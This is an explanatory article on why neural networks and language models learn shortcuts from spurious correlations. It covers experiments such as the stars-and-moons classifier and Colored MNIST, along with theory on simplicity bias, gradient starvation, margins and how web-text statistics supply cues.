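# Why language models trained on internet text learn shortcuts, and how this compares with spurious correlations in other machine learning systems

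## What a shortcut is, and what counts as one in a language model

In machine learning, a shortcut is a rule that gives right answers on data like the system's training data, but relies on a pattern other than the one the developers intended. The rule fails when that pattern no longer predicts the right answer. Researchers have found shortcuts in image classifiers, medical software, game-playing agents and language models, and use several names for them, including spurious correlations, dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect.

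*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the pattern with a toy experiment. The researchers trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures arranged the same way, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers removed the link between shape and position. It had learned to classify the objects by position. Nothing in the training pictures showed that this was wrong, because position predicted the label as well as shape did.

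A cue is any property of an input that helps to predict the answer, whether or not anyone intended its use. In this example, position, shape and the number of white pixels are all cues (the moons were smaller than the stars). Shape is the core feature, the property that people meant the network to use. The link between position and label is a spurious correlation, since it holds in the training data but not in general, and a rule that relies on it is a shortcut. An in-distribution test uses new examples drawn in the same way as the training data, while an out-of-distribution test uses examples that differ systematically from that data, for instance by breaking a spurious correlation.

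In real data, a spurious cue rarely agrees with the right answer every time. Suppose one in twenty of the training stars had been in a moon's corner. Those stars would form a minority group, in which the cue disagrees with the right answer, and the other stars would form a majority group, in which it agrees. A rule based only on position would get every minority star wrong and still score 95% on stars overall.

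Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules into four sets, each inside the one before:

1. All possible rules, including useless ones. "Call it a star if there is a white pixel" fails at once, because both shapes contain white pixels.
2. Rules that fit the training pictures. Some of them fit only those pictures and fail on new ones of the same kind, which is overfitting.
3. Rules that also pass the in-distribution test. Position, shape and pixel count all get this far, and more tests of the same kind will never separate them.
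4. The intended rule, which goes by shape and still works when position or size changes.

So the usual safeguard in machine learning, a test on examples held back from training, catches overfitting but misses shortcuts. More than one rule can pass this test, and a network's design partly determines which one it learns. A convolutional network, for example, could not have learned the position shortcut, because it scans the whole picture with the same small pattern detectors. The result also depends on simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to find and rely on simple predictive patterns before complex ones. Geirhos and colleagues concede that which rule counts as the intended one is "in the eye of the beholder".

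Clever Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. In 1907, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was responding to involuntary changes in its questioner's posture and face. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when it could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when it could not.

### How a language model learns from text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for". Its example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write text, a model picks a token from such a list, adds it to the end of the text and repeats.

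Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text, most of it from the web. One open collection, Dolma, holds three trillion tokens. The text needs no human labels, because the token to be predicted is already in it. The cross-entropy loss measures how bad a prediction is. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the text in the example continues with "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If it continues with "that", the loss is −ln 0.08, or about 2.53. The training program averages this loss over many tokens, adjusts the model's weights (the numbers inside the network) slightly to lower the average, and repeats the process with more text.

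Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on a smaller set of examples, for a task or a style of behaviour. For a chat assistant, this usually includes instruction tuning, which uses the same cross-entropy loss on requests paired with good responses. Developers then train the model, often by reinforcement learning (training by reward), to produce the kind of response that people preferred when they compared two.

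### Every cue that predicts the next token is legitimate

The stars and moons came with labels, so "the right answer" had a meaning before training began. In pretraining, the only right answer is the token that came next in the text, so any cue that helps predict it is legitimate.

Another of Jurafsky and Martin's examples is "The professor said that he". A model trained on many such sentences may come to associate professors with male pronouns. Suppose that "he" follows the first four words in 70 cases out of 100 and "she" in the other 30. A model that gave each pronoun a probability of 0.5 would have an average loss of 0.69, while one that gave them 0.7 and 0.3 would have a loss of 0.61, the lowest any split can give. The association is therefore correct as a prediction of the text. It becomes a fault when someone asks the model which person in a story about a man and a woman is the professor,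 and the model picks the man regardless of the story.

Labels enter when someone uses the model for a task. To make a language model classify sentiment, Jurafsky and Martin suggest feeding it "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and comparing the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token. The model is still predicting the next token, but now one token is right and the other wrong because of what the sentence means, so a cue that was harmless in pretraining can mislead it. Often the cue will also help. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* that larger countries tend to get more mentions in web text, though France gets more than Brazil. A model that judged size by mentions would therefore often be right, but it would get that pair wrong.

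Predicting text and answering correctly are different goals. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) treats pretraining as density estimation, which means matching the probability distribution of the training text. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would never state a falsehood, but it would match that distribution badly. The paper also shows that a model that fits the text well should be expected to produce some falsehoods, even if the text contained none.

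Not all of those falsehoods come from shortcuts. A shortcut relies on a misleading cue, but a model can get a stranger's birthday wrong without one, because the date follows from no pattern in the data. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), a different paper from *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describes a case closer to a shortcut. Where correct facts are rare or inconsistently worded, an imbalance in the pretraining text can make a false continuation more probable than the true one.

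Fine-tuning supplies correct answers but doesn't specify how the model should reach them. *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) notes that a model can lower its token-level loss on reasoning problems by drawing real inferences, but also by linking keywords to answers, memorising answer tokens or matching templates. Image classifiers have the same problem, because they are trained on pictures and labels without being told which features make a bird a waterbird. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) treats both image labelling and next-token prediction as tasks that leave room for shortcuts. Language models differ in that most of their learning happens before anyone has specified the task.

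### The dispute over which correlations are spurious

Even when a task has labelled data, researchers disagree about which cues a language model may use. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) took the strictest position in *Competency Problems*. They argued that in a task that requires understanding language, no single word should carry any information about the label on its own. With two possible labels, the probability of each given any one word should be exactly 0.5. In their example, film reviews that contain "amazing" are mostly favourable, but a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone, because it can appear under a negation or in sarcasm. Gardner and colleagues grant that using the word helps if the goal is only to sort reviews accurately, but they are concerned with building and testing machines that understand how language expresses sentiment.

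They also modelled how such correlations get into a data set. Suppose a writer draws from balanced examples, but whenever "amazing" appears with a negative label, discards the example with probability r and draws another. Among the remaining examples with the word, the share of positive ones is 1/(2 − r), which is one half when r is zero and two thirds when r is 0.5. Collecting more data in the same way does not reduce that share.

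Models learn correlations between individual words and labels. In one experiment, researchers gave single words to a model fine-tuned on SNLI. This dataset consists of sentence pairs labeled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. The model assigned a label an average probability 7.9% to 14.7% higher for words with strong statistical links to that label than for weakly linked words.

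It is hard to decide how far to apply this rule. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, describe a training set of four phrases, in which "very good" and "not bad" are labelled positive and "very bad" and "not good" negative. Each word appears equally often with each label, so the set passes Gardner's test. A model can still memorise the two-word sequences, or 2-grams (an n-gram is a sequence of n words or tokens), and then misread "not very good". Dataset builders could also balance pairs and then longer combinations, but once they had balanced every combination up to the length of the longest text, there would be nothing left to learn. Even before that point, balancing would remove some knowledge that a model ought to have, such as that people are usually happy to receive a gift.

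Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that the rule groups together different kinds of correlation. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may correlate with positive reviews if the reviewers happen to like pizza. Other reviewers may not like pizza, but they would probably still use "amazing" as praise. Changing "pizza" to "movie" usually keeps the review positive, while changing "amazing" to "greasy" makes it negative.

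Eisenstein works this out in a small grammar where a number α sets how strongly pizza goes with praise and sushi with complaint. The share of pizza sentences that are positive is (1 + α)/2, or 80% when α is 0.6. α could be negative among other diners, and a model that relied on "pizza" as a sign of praise would then be wrong more often than right. For every word to be uninformative on its own, α must be zero and negated phrases ("wasn't delicious") must be exactly as common as plain ones in both praise and complaint. Real text almost never meets these conditions. Even if it did, adding "not" would still reverse the sentiment of a sentence, so a word can affect sentiment without being correlated with it. Eisenstein concludes that statistics alone cannot identify the harmful correlations, and that doing so requires knowledge of the task.

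Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, express that knowledge using two probabilities. A feature's probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if something else replaced the feature. Its probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example that lacks it, and has a different label, would produce the label. A director's name in a film review scores low on both, so a model should ignore it. The word "not" is necessary but not sufficient. For example, "The differential will not grow" contradicts a statement that the differential compounds over time, but nobody could tell what the label should be if "not" were blanked out. A model therefore has to use the word, and goes wrong only if it ignores the rest of the sentence.

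Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as one minus its probability of sufficiency. They admit that, read strictly, this arguably makes every feature in language spurious, since context can change any feature's effect. Their definition is therefore closer to Gardner's than their examples suggest. They disagree with Gardner mainly over what a model should do about such features.

That disagreement affects how to test for shortcuts. A tester can check whether a model relies on a director's name by swapping the name and seeing whether the answer changes. Swapping out "not" shows little, because the answer should change. The tester instead needs examples that share the cue but have different right answers, and such examples tend to be unfamiliar to the model in other ways too. Joshi and colleagues encountered this problem with word overlap, where a model predicts that one sentence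 implies another because they share most of their words. On high-overlap pairs where that prediction is wrong, RoBERTa-large was right 93.6% of the time when the pairs came from MNLI, the data set it had trained on, but 56.2% of the time when they came from HANS, a test set built for this purpose. The HANS pairs also use grammar that is rare in MNLI. A poor score on an out-of-distribution test therefore doesn't, by itself, measure how much a model relies on a shortcut.

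### A working definition

Researchers still have not agreed on what makes a correlation spurious. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers to find out why researchers call correlations spurious. In 44% of the papers, the reason was that the correlation does not generalise to new data; in 36%, that it is irrelevant to the task; in 28%, that it does harm; and in 18%, that a human would not use it (a paper could give several reasons). Only 4% used the causal definition that is standard in statistics.

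From here on, "shortcut" means a learned rule that works on data like the training data, relies on an unintended cue, and fails when that cue misleads. This definition combines the two most common complaints in Bell and Wang's count. It requires both because failure alone would also cover errors like the invented birthday, and objecting to an unintended cue that never misled anyone would be a matter of taste.

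The main reason to prefer this definition is that an experiment can test it by changing the association between the cue and the answer while keeping everything else the same. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) formally assumes such a change, with training and test data differing only in the association between the shortcut feature and the label, for example between gender and occupation in short biographies. The definition also applies to both images and text, and it treats "amazing" and "not" as fair evidence unless a model ignores the words around them.

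The drawback is that somebody has to state the intention. Bell and Wang complain that researchers who appeal to generalisation rarely specify which new data they mean. Whether a correlation is spurious also depends on the task. Steinmann and colleagues observe that a watery background is a spurious cue when the aim is to sort birds by their bodies, but when the aim is to sort them by habitat, the background is the relevant cue and the body is the spurious one.

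The wording of a question often determines what answer a language model is meant to give. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) use the example of asking who the president of the U.S. is. Without further context, the sensible answer at the time was Joe Biden. If the context specifies the year 2019, the answer is Donald Trump, and if it specifies the first season of *The West Wing*, the answer is Josiah Bartlet. A model that answers the bare question with the most familiar name is not taking a shortcut, because the question allows only a default answer. It is taking a shortcut if it gives the same name when the question specifies 2019. Researchers can detect this with a paired test, in which they ask two versions of a question that differ in one decisive fact and check whether the answer changes as it should. They can't detect it from the bare question alone.

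## Theory: why gradient descent picks up the easy cue first

The network that told stars from moons by their position could have used shape instead. Networks often rely on the easier cue even when the harder one is more accurate. Researchers have explained this in several ways, mostly using artificial data in which they control how simple each cue is and how often it is wrong.

### Simplicity bias

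In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured the simplicity of a cue by the number of cuts needed to separate the two labels. If every positive example has a value above zero and every negative example a value below it, one cut is enough. In their harder cues, positive and negative examples alternate in bands along a line, so five bands take four cuts and seven bands take six.

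Shah and colleagues built a data set in which each example had one simple cue and 49 five-band cues, and any one of the 50 predicted the label perfectly. To see which cues a trained network used, they shuffled a cue's values among the test examples, which broke its link with the label. Shuffling the simple cue reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the other 49 had no effect. When they removed the simple cue, networks trained on the same number of examples got everything right, which showed that the networks could learn the bands.

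The result also held for pictures. Each picture in a second data set showed a handwritten digit above a photograph, with zeros always paired with cars and ones with trucks. Four standard image networks relied only on the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could reach 95.4% accuracy from the photographs.

Shah and colleagues then weakened the simple cue so that it predicted the label only 95% of the time, while each seven-band cue still predicted it perfectly. Six small networks relied on the simple cue anyway and scored 94% to 95% on new examples. Their accuracy on the training examples was between 98% and 99.9%, higher than the simple cue alone could have given them. They must have fitted many of its exceptions one by one instead of learning a seven-band cue, which had no exceptions.

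Shah and colleagues proved that when a network with one hidden layer is trained on data with a simple cue and a three-band cue, the weights on the simple cue end up larger by a factor of roughly √d, where d is the number of inputs. The weights on the banded cue barely move from their random starting values. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) later gave a rigorous general definition of simplicity bias for such networks and showed that they have it.

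Simplicity bias explains shortcuts only if real spurious cues are simpler than core features. Shah and colleagues hypothesize that they are. This is plausible for a green background or a familiar word, but their measure of simplicity, the number of straight cuts needed to separate the classes, is hard to apply to either.

### Gradient starvation

Gradient descent calculates how much a small change in each weight would change the loss, and uses these slopes to lower it. The slopes together form the gradient, and each training example contributes to it.

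With two labels, a network gives each example a score. The example's margin m is the size of that score, positive if the score favours the right label and negative if it favours the wrong one. The cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e^−m), and the example's effect on the weights is proportional to 1/(1 + e^m), the probability that the network gives to the wrong label. This probability is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.007 at a margin of 5, whichever cue produced the margin. So once position alone gives a picture of a star a margin of 5, the network can learn very little more about shape from that picture.

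*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for cases where one feature appears in every example of a class and another in only some. Learning the frequent feature shrinks the gradient, so the network learns the rarer one slowly. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) extended the idea to features that differ in strength. By their definition, one feature starves another if making the first stronger reduces the network's final response to the second. They proved that this happens when two features differ in strength and the network's learning of them is coupled. The proof assumes two labels, two features and a very wide network whose output is approximately linear in its weights.

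In the simplest experiment by Pezeshki and colleagues, two classes of points curved around each other in a plane. A network trained on these points used both coordinates and drew a curved boundary. The researchers then moved the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the classes, and the network learned to use only the horizontal coordinate. Training for longer, switching optimizers and adding the usual safeguards against overfitting did not restore the curved boundary.

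Pezeshki and colleagues also tested a remedy, called spectral decoupling, which penalises large output scores. They used Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that a network must sort into low (0 to 4) and high (5 to 9). Colour agreed with the label in 80% to 90% of the training pictures but only 10% of the test pictures. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so shape could give at most 75% accuracy. Test accuracy was 23.7% with ordinary training and 68.4% with the penalty. Tests on coloured pictures without digits confirmed that both networks had learned colour. The penalised network had also learned shape, which usually outweighed colour. This supports the explanation, because the penalty made the network learn the neglected feature without removing the easy cue. However, they used the test pictures to choose the strength of the penalty, which would not be possible for someone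 who did not know the shortcut in advance.

They describe a network trained on a book of chess games in which red arrows mark the best moves. It can fit the whole book by following the arrows, and then nothing in training pushes it to learn chess. They think the problem is the failure to learn chess, and that learning the arrows is harmless in itself. They add that starvation can be useful, because ignoring weaker features protects the network from overfitting if the strong feature also holds in new data.

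The order in which a network learns two cues depends on how often each is right as well as on its strength. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derive a condition for the spurious cue to come first, also for networks that are approximately linear in their weights:

strength of spurious cue × (2α − 1) > strength of core feature

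Here α is the majority group's share of the training data, so 2α − 1 is the majority share minus the minority share. The spurious cue needs to be only 1.11 times as strong as the core feature at α = 0.95, but five times as strong at α = 0.6. Fazla and Hashemi do not strictly define "strength", so nobody can use the condition to predict what a network will learn from a given data set.

### Why large margins favour the shortcut

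Under gradient starvation, the majority examples stop contributing much to the gradient, but the minority examples have negative margins and still contribute strongly. The network can memorise the minority examples instead of learning the core feature from them, as Shah and colleagues showed.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, trace shortcuts to the way cross-entropy rewards large margins. The loss falls from 0.0067 at a margin of 5 to 0.00005 at a margin of 10 but never reaches zero, so training keeps enlarging the margins after the network classifies every example correctly. In a linear model, gradient descent tends towards the rule that gives the largest margins for a given size of weights or, equivalently, the one that needs the smallest weights for a given margin.

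An invented example shows how this can favour a shortcut. Suppose that the core feature has the value +1 or −1 and always matches the label. The spurious cue has the value +10 or −10 and matches the label in all but two training examples. Each of those two has a peculiarity of size 5 that no other example shares, such as a speck in one corner of the picture. Two rules give every training example a margin of 1:

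- The core rule puts a weight of 1 on the core feature. The sum of the squared weights is 1.
- The shortcut rule puts a weight of 0.1 on the cue, which gives the majority a margin of 1 and the two exceptions −1. It then puts a weight of 0.4 on each peculiarity, which adds 2 to each exception. The sum of the squared weights is 0.01 + 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.33.

The shortcut rule achieves the same margins as the core feature with smaller weights, although the core feature is never wrong. The rule with the smallest weights combines them, with the cue supplying about 0.75 of a majority example's margin and the core feature 0.25. The model has not memorised any peculiarity of a new exception, so the exception's margin is 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 and the rule misclassifies it. With seven or more exceptions in the training data, memorising them would take larger weights than using the core feature, and the core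 feature would supply more than half of the margin.

This argument seems to conflict with the experiments on simplicity bias, in which a network that combined all the cues would have had a larger margin than one that used a single cue. Pezeshki and colleagues distinguish the margin in the input from the margin in the hidden layer, where the network has already transformed the input. A network can have a large margin in its hidden layer even if a small change to the input would change its answer.

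### A proof with an XOR signal

Most of these proofs treat the network as linear or nearly linear, which leaves out feature learning, the process by which a network builds useful combinations of its inputs. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) follows a nonlinear network through training.

Each of their examples is a list of d values, all +1 or −1. The label is the exclusive or (XOR) of the first two values: positive if they differ and negative if they are the same. Neither value predicts the label by itself, so the network has to combine them. The third value is the spurious cue. It equals the label in a fraction 1 − λ of the examples (the majority group) and is the opposite of the label in the remaining fraction λ (the minority group). The other values are random noise.

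The network has two layers. Each neuron in the first layer takes a weighted sum of the inputs and passes it on if it is positive, and the second layer adds up the neurons' outputs with positive or negative weights. Training uses stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a batch of examples, here freshly drawn every time. It goes through three phases:

1. **Alignment.** In a very short first phase, each neuron's weight on the cue takes the same sign as the neuron's output weight. From then on, every neuron pushes the answer in the direction of the cue.
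2. **Rapid growth.** The weight on the cue grows exponentially. The XOR weights also grow, but each step gives them an extra boost that is smaller by a factor of about √d, which is 100 when d is 10,000. The cue correlates with the label by itself, so it produces a gradient from the first step. XOR produces almost none until a neuron already happens to respond to the right pair. By the end of this phase, the network's answer matches the cue on nearly every example.
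3. **Suppression.** This phase takes up most of the training. Majority examples now have a margin of about +γ and minority examples about −γ. As γ rises, the majority's pull shrinks in proportion to e^−γ, so the cue's growth slows. The growth of the XOR weights shrinks by a similar factor and almost stops.

LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, with high probability, accuracy at the end of this training is at least 1 − d^−C on the majority group and at most d^−C on the minority group, where C is a large constant. As d grows, majority accuracy tends to 1 and minority accuracy to 0. In one version of the theorem, the network is trained on about as much data as it would need to learn XOR without the cue.

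Unlike the first two phases, the third requires λ to be much smaller than 1/log d, so the minority share must approach zero as d grows. Minority examples still pull strongly against the cue, but under this assumption there are too few of them to matter.

If λ stays fixed, the cue's growth comes to a halt. Setting the majority's total pull equal to the minority's gives

(1 − λ)/(1 + e^γ) = λ/(1 + e^−γ), so γ = ln((1 − λ)/λ).

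With a 10% minority, the two balance at a margin of about 2.2. Both groups still exert some pull there, and both pull towards XOR, because it gives the right answer for every example. In an idealized calculation for one neuron, LaBonte and Muthukumar find that the XOR weight then grows at the rate 2λ(1 − λ)γ. That rate is about 0.40 for a 10% minority and 0.09 for a 1% minority, so XOR would overtake the cue in both cases, but would take more than four times as long with the 1% minority.

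Their simulations with 100 inputs partly agree. When the minority share was large enough, several neurons learned to respond to XOR at around step 500, and the network eventually classified both groups correctly. In a run with a 10% minority, XOR remained suppressed. Even in the successful networks, some neurons responded to the cue and others to XOR. There is still no full proof for a fixed minority share.

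### Shortcuts as short descriptions

In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) ask which rule a network will have learned after training on N examples, rather than following the network step by step as the proofs above do. They answer this using the minimum description length principle, under which the best explanation of a dataset is the one that allows the shortest complete description of it.

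Suppose that two people have the same N pictures, and one of them wants to send the other the labels in as few bits as possible. The sender can first transmit a rule that turns pictures into probabilities for the labels. This takes L bits, with more for a more complicated rule. Each label then takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability that the rule gave to the correct label. This is the cross-entropy loss again, measured in bits. Its average has two parts: H, the randomness that no rule could remove, and D, the excess that comes from this rule's imperfect predictions. The expected total is

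L + N × (H + D).

Since N × H is the same for every rule, the best rule has the lowest L + N × D. This total includes L only once but D for every example, so more data can justify a more complicated rule.

Here are three invented rules for sorting photographs of birds. The shortcut uses the background, takes 100 bits to describe and wastes 0.30 bits per label. The robust rule uses the bird, takes 1,000 bits to describe and wastes 0.05 bits per label. The third rule also detects signs of where each photograph came from and uses patterns specific to each source. It takes 50,000 bits to describe and wastes no bits.

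| Number of examples | Shortcut | Robust rule | Rule that uses the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | **400** | 1,050 | 50,000 |
| 100,000 | 30,100 | **6,000** | 50,000 |
| 2,000,000 | 600,100 | 101,000 | **50,000** |

The first two rules have equal totals when 100 + 0.30N = 1,000 + 0.05N, or N = 3,600. The robust rule and the third rule have equal totals when 1,000 + 0.05N = 50,000, or N = 980,000. The robust rule therefore has the lowest total only between those two values of N. Below 3,600, the first shortcut has the lowest total because there is too little data to justify the robust rule's complexity. Above 980,000, there is enough data to justify the third rule, another shortcut that predicts the training data better but may fail on photographs from a new source.

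The lower limit depends on the size of the minority group, the examples on which the shortcut fails. Suppose the robust rule is never wrong and takes 900 more bits to describe than the shortcut. If the shortcut fails on 5% of examples, it needs about 0.29 extra bits per label even with the best possible probabilities, so the robust rule gives the shorter total description after about 3,100 examples. If it fails on 0.1%, it needs only 0.011 extra bits per label, and the changeover comes after about 79,000 examples. The data contain about 160 exceptions at the first changeover and 80 at the second, so the number of exceptions varies far less than the number of examples. This fits the XOR theorem, in which the model still relies on the shortcut when the minority group is vanishingly small.

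Marty and colleagues tested the theory on a version of Colored MNIST with up to three cues: the digit's shape, its colour and a watermark in the last column of pixels. In one setting, shape was always right and colour was right 75% of the time. In the other, shape was right 85% of the time and colour was useless by itself, but the watermark showed which of two sources a picture came from, and therefore how its colour related to the label. To use the watermark, a network had to memorise 100 patterns.

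They trained small networks on data sets of different sizes and found the size at which each network's main cue changed. Across many versions of the task, the predicted and observed sizes had a correlation of 0.976. In the first setting, networks switched from colour to shape as the data grew, and needed less data to switch when colour was less reliable. In the second, networks relied on shape most at intermediate sizes, then came to rely mainly on the watermark. This change required more data when there were more watermark patterns. The networks changed gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch.

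The agreement is impressive but less independent than it looks. To estimate how many bits a rule takes to describe, Marty and colleagues trained networks on data in which only one cue was informative and added up their excess loss until they had learned it. A "simple" rule is therefore one that this kind of network learns from few examples. The test shows that how fast networks learn each cue on its own predicts which one they rely on when more than one is informative, but it doesn't explain why they learn colour faster than shape.

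### Gradient noise and large steps

Two recent papers suggest that the details of training can reduce how much a model relies on the easy cue. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) treats each training example as a player with two strategies. The example's gradient can mainly train either a group of neurons that detects the core feature or one that detects the shortcut. The payoff is the drop in the example's loss, and it is higher when other examples in the batch use the same strategy, because the batch's average gradient determines the weight update. The strategy with the higher payoff then spreads to more examples.

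Training can settle with every example using the core strategy or with every example using the shortcut. If the shortcut neurons have a head start, the core strategy may have a higher payoff when every example uses it but a lower payoff when examples are evenly split between the two. Li and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, full-batch training, which computes each step from all the examples, ends with every example using the shortcut. Random small batches can lead to the opposite result because some happen to contain mostly core-strategy examples, which then have high payoffs.

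This seems to contradict LaBonte and Muthukumar, whose network also trained on batches, but their theorem requires batches so large that the gradient has little noise. Their network also has to learn its XOR neurons from scratch, whereas Li and colleagues assume that the core neurons already exist and work separately from the shortcut neurons. Li and colleagues therefore leave out the part of training in which the XOR network fails.

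The experimental evidence is modest. On Colored MNIST, with colour matching the label 90% of the time, training on batches of 128 instead of full batches raised in-distribution test accuracy from 97.1% to 98.1%. Neither network relied on colour alone. Even if all the errors fell in the minority group, where colour doesn't match the label, the full-batch network got at least 71% of that group right and the small-batch network at least 81%.

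The evidence on the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, is broader. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found that larger rates reduced reliance on spurious cues in several kinds of network and on data ranging from artificial puzzles to photographs. The data included a version of the stars and moons in which 10% of the training pictures broke the link between position and label. The benefit is limited because training breaks down if the steps are too large.

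Barsbey and colleagues propose that large steps make the network's scores grow quickly while it still relies on the easy cue, so it becomes confidently wrong about the minority of examples where the cue is misleading. If 2.5% of examples are in the minority, as in their Colored MNIST data, and the margins are +1 for the majority and −1 for the minority, the minority accounts for about 10% of the total loss. At margins of +5 and −5, it accounts for 95%. The next steps are then mostly corrections for the minority, and large steps can disrupt the neurons that detect the shortcut. With small steps, the network can keep those neurons and memorise the exceptions. In their experiments, networks also did better on tests without the spurious correlation when the minority's share of the loss had peaked higher. They acknowledge that this is far from a complete explanation.

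Large steps don't always help. Shah and colleagues gave their networks a simple cue that was right 95% of the time, and the networks still relied on it after a search over learning rates, batch sizes and two other settings. The mechanism also needs some minority examples, where the easy cue is wrong. If the cue is right for every training example, as with the digits above the cars and trucks, the network is never confidently wrong, so larger steps have no confident errors to amplify.

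### Limits of the proofs

All these proofs concern small networks or idealized learners. Shah and colleagues, like LaBonte and Muthukumar, analyse networks with one hidden layer, while Pezeshki and colleagues and Fazla and Hashemi treat the network as approximately linear in its weights. Marty and colleagues assume a learner that always finds the shortest description, and test this on networks with two hidden layers. The theorists also decide in advance which input properties count as cues, and usually allow only two that matter.

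In these theorems, every example also has a single binary label, so once a cue predicts that label, the model has nothing more to learn from the example. A language model uses the same weights to predict many thousands of different tokens in varied contexts, so a feature that gets no gradient from one prediction may still get some from another. None of these theorems can be used to estimate how often that happens.

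## Theory: what next-token prediction and web text add

A language model predicts a token at every position in its training text, so thousands of different cues and skills can each lower its loss at some positions. How often each one helps partly determines which ones the model learns and in what order.

### Frequency times bits

With the cross-entropy loss measured in bits, learning a cue lowers the average loss per token by

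share of tokens on which the cue helps × bits it saves on each of them.

As an invented example, suppose that a shallow cue, such as the previous two words, lowers the loss by 0.5 bits on one token in 1,000, and a skill, such as multiplying two-digit numbers, lowers it by 3 bits on one token in a million. The cue then lowers the average loss by 0.0005 bits and the skill lowers it by 0.000003 bits. The cue's reduction is about 167 times as large, although the skill helps six times as much whenever it applies. The gradient is an average over the same tokens, so the cue will usually have far more influence on early training.

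The model may still learn to multiply later. A corpus of three trillion tokens, the size of Dolma, would contain three million tokens on which this skill helps. A model with spare capacity can learn the cue first and then lower its loss further by learning the skill.

The cue is a bigger obstacle when it predicts the same tokens as the skill, because the better the cue works, the less the model gains by learning the skill. If the answer to a kind of question is "yes" half the time, a blind guess has an average loss of 1 bit. If a familiar phrase in the question predicts the answer 90% of the time, a model that relies on the phrase has an average loss of 0.47 bits. A skill that always gave the right answer would then reduce the loss by only 0.47 bits instead of 1. If the phrase were right 99% of the time, the skill would reduce the loss by only 0.08 bits.

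### Properties of web text that supply cues

Word frequencies in natural text roughly follow a Zipfian distribution, in which a few words are very common and most are rare. In the textbook version, the second most common word appears half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, the top 100 would then make up 43% of the text and the rarer half of the vocabulary less than 6%. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text. "Head" followed "his", "her", "my" or "your" 18.9 million times, and "gallbladder" 17,419 times. A model sees many examples of common words and few of rare ones, and when it has no other information, the common word is the better guess.

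Kim, Chung and colleagues (*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, 2026) measured how closely a corpus's word frequencies match those of a benchmark. They selected documents from a web corpus to match seven benchmarks to different degrees, and trained a 1.34-billion-parameter model on 70 billion tokens of each selection. Accuracy on the seven benchmarks rose almost linearly as the match improved, by about 14 percentage points per bit, while accuracy on four other benchmarks showed no such trend. The web corpora they studied already contained nearly all of the benchmarks' vocabulary, but differed in how often each word appeared. Selecting documents by their words also changes the mix of topics and styles, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of word frequency.

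How often people write about something also differs from how often it happens. Gordon and Van Durme call this reporting bias, and it arises because people write down what is notable and leave out what everyone knows. In their data, "murdered" appears 2.8 million times and "breathed" 0.7 million times. "Was late" is 15 times as common as "was on time". Plane crashes get more than twice as many mentions as motorcycle crashes, although the United States had 83 plane crashes and 101,474 motorcycle crashes in 2006. A model that used mentions to judge which kind of crash is more common would be taking a shortcut.

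Text does contain some of the missing knowledge indirectly. Gordon and Van Durme point out that "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people have two legs, and that "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually break. A language model trains on these sentences too, so it need not judge what is normal by counting mentions. The problem also extends beyond plain text. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) examines reporting bias as a possible cause of reasoning failures in models trained on images and captions.

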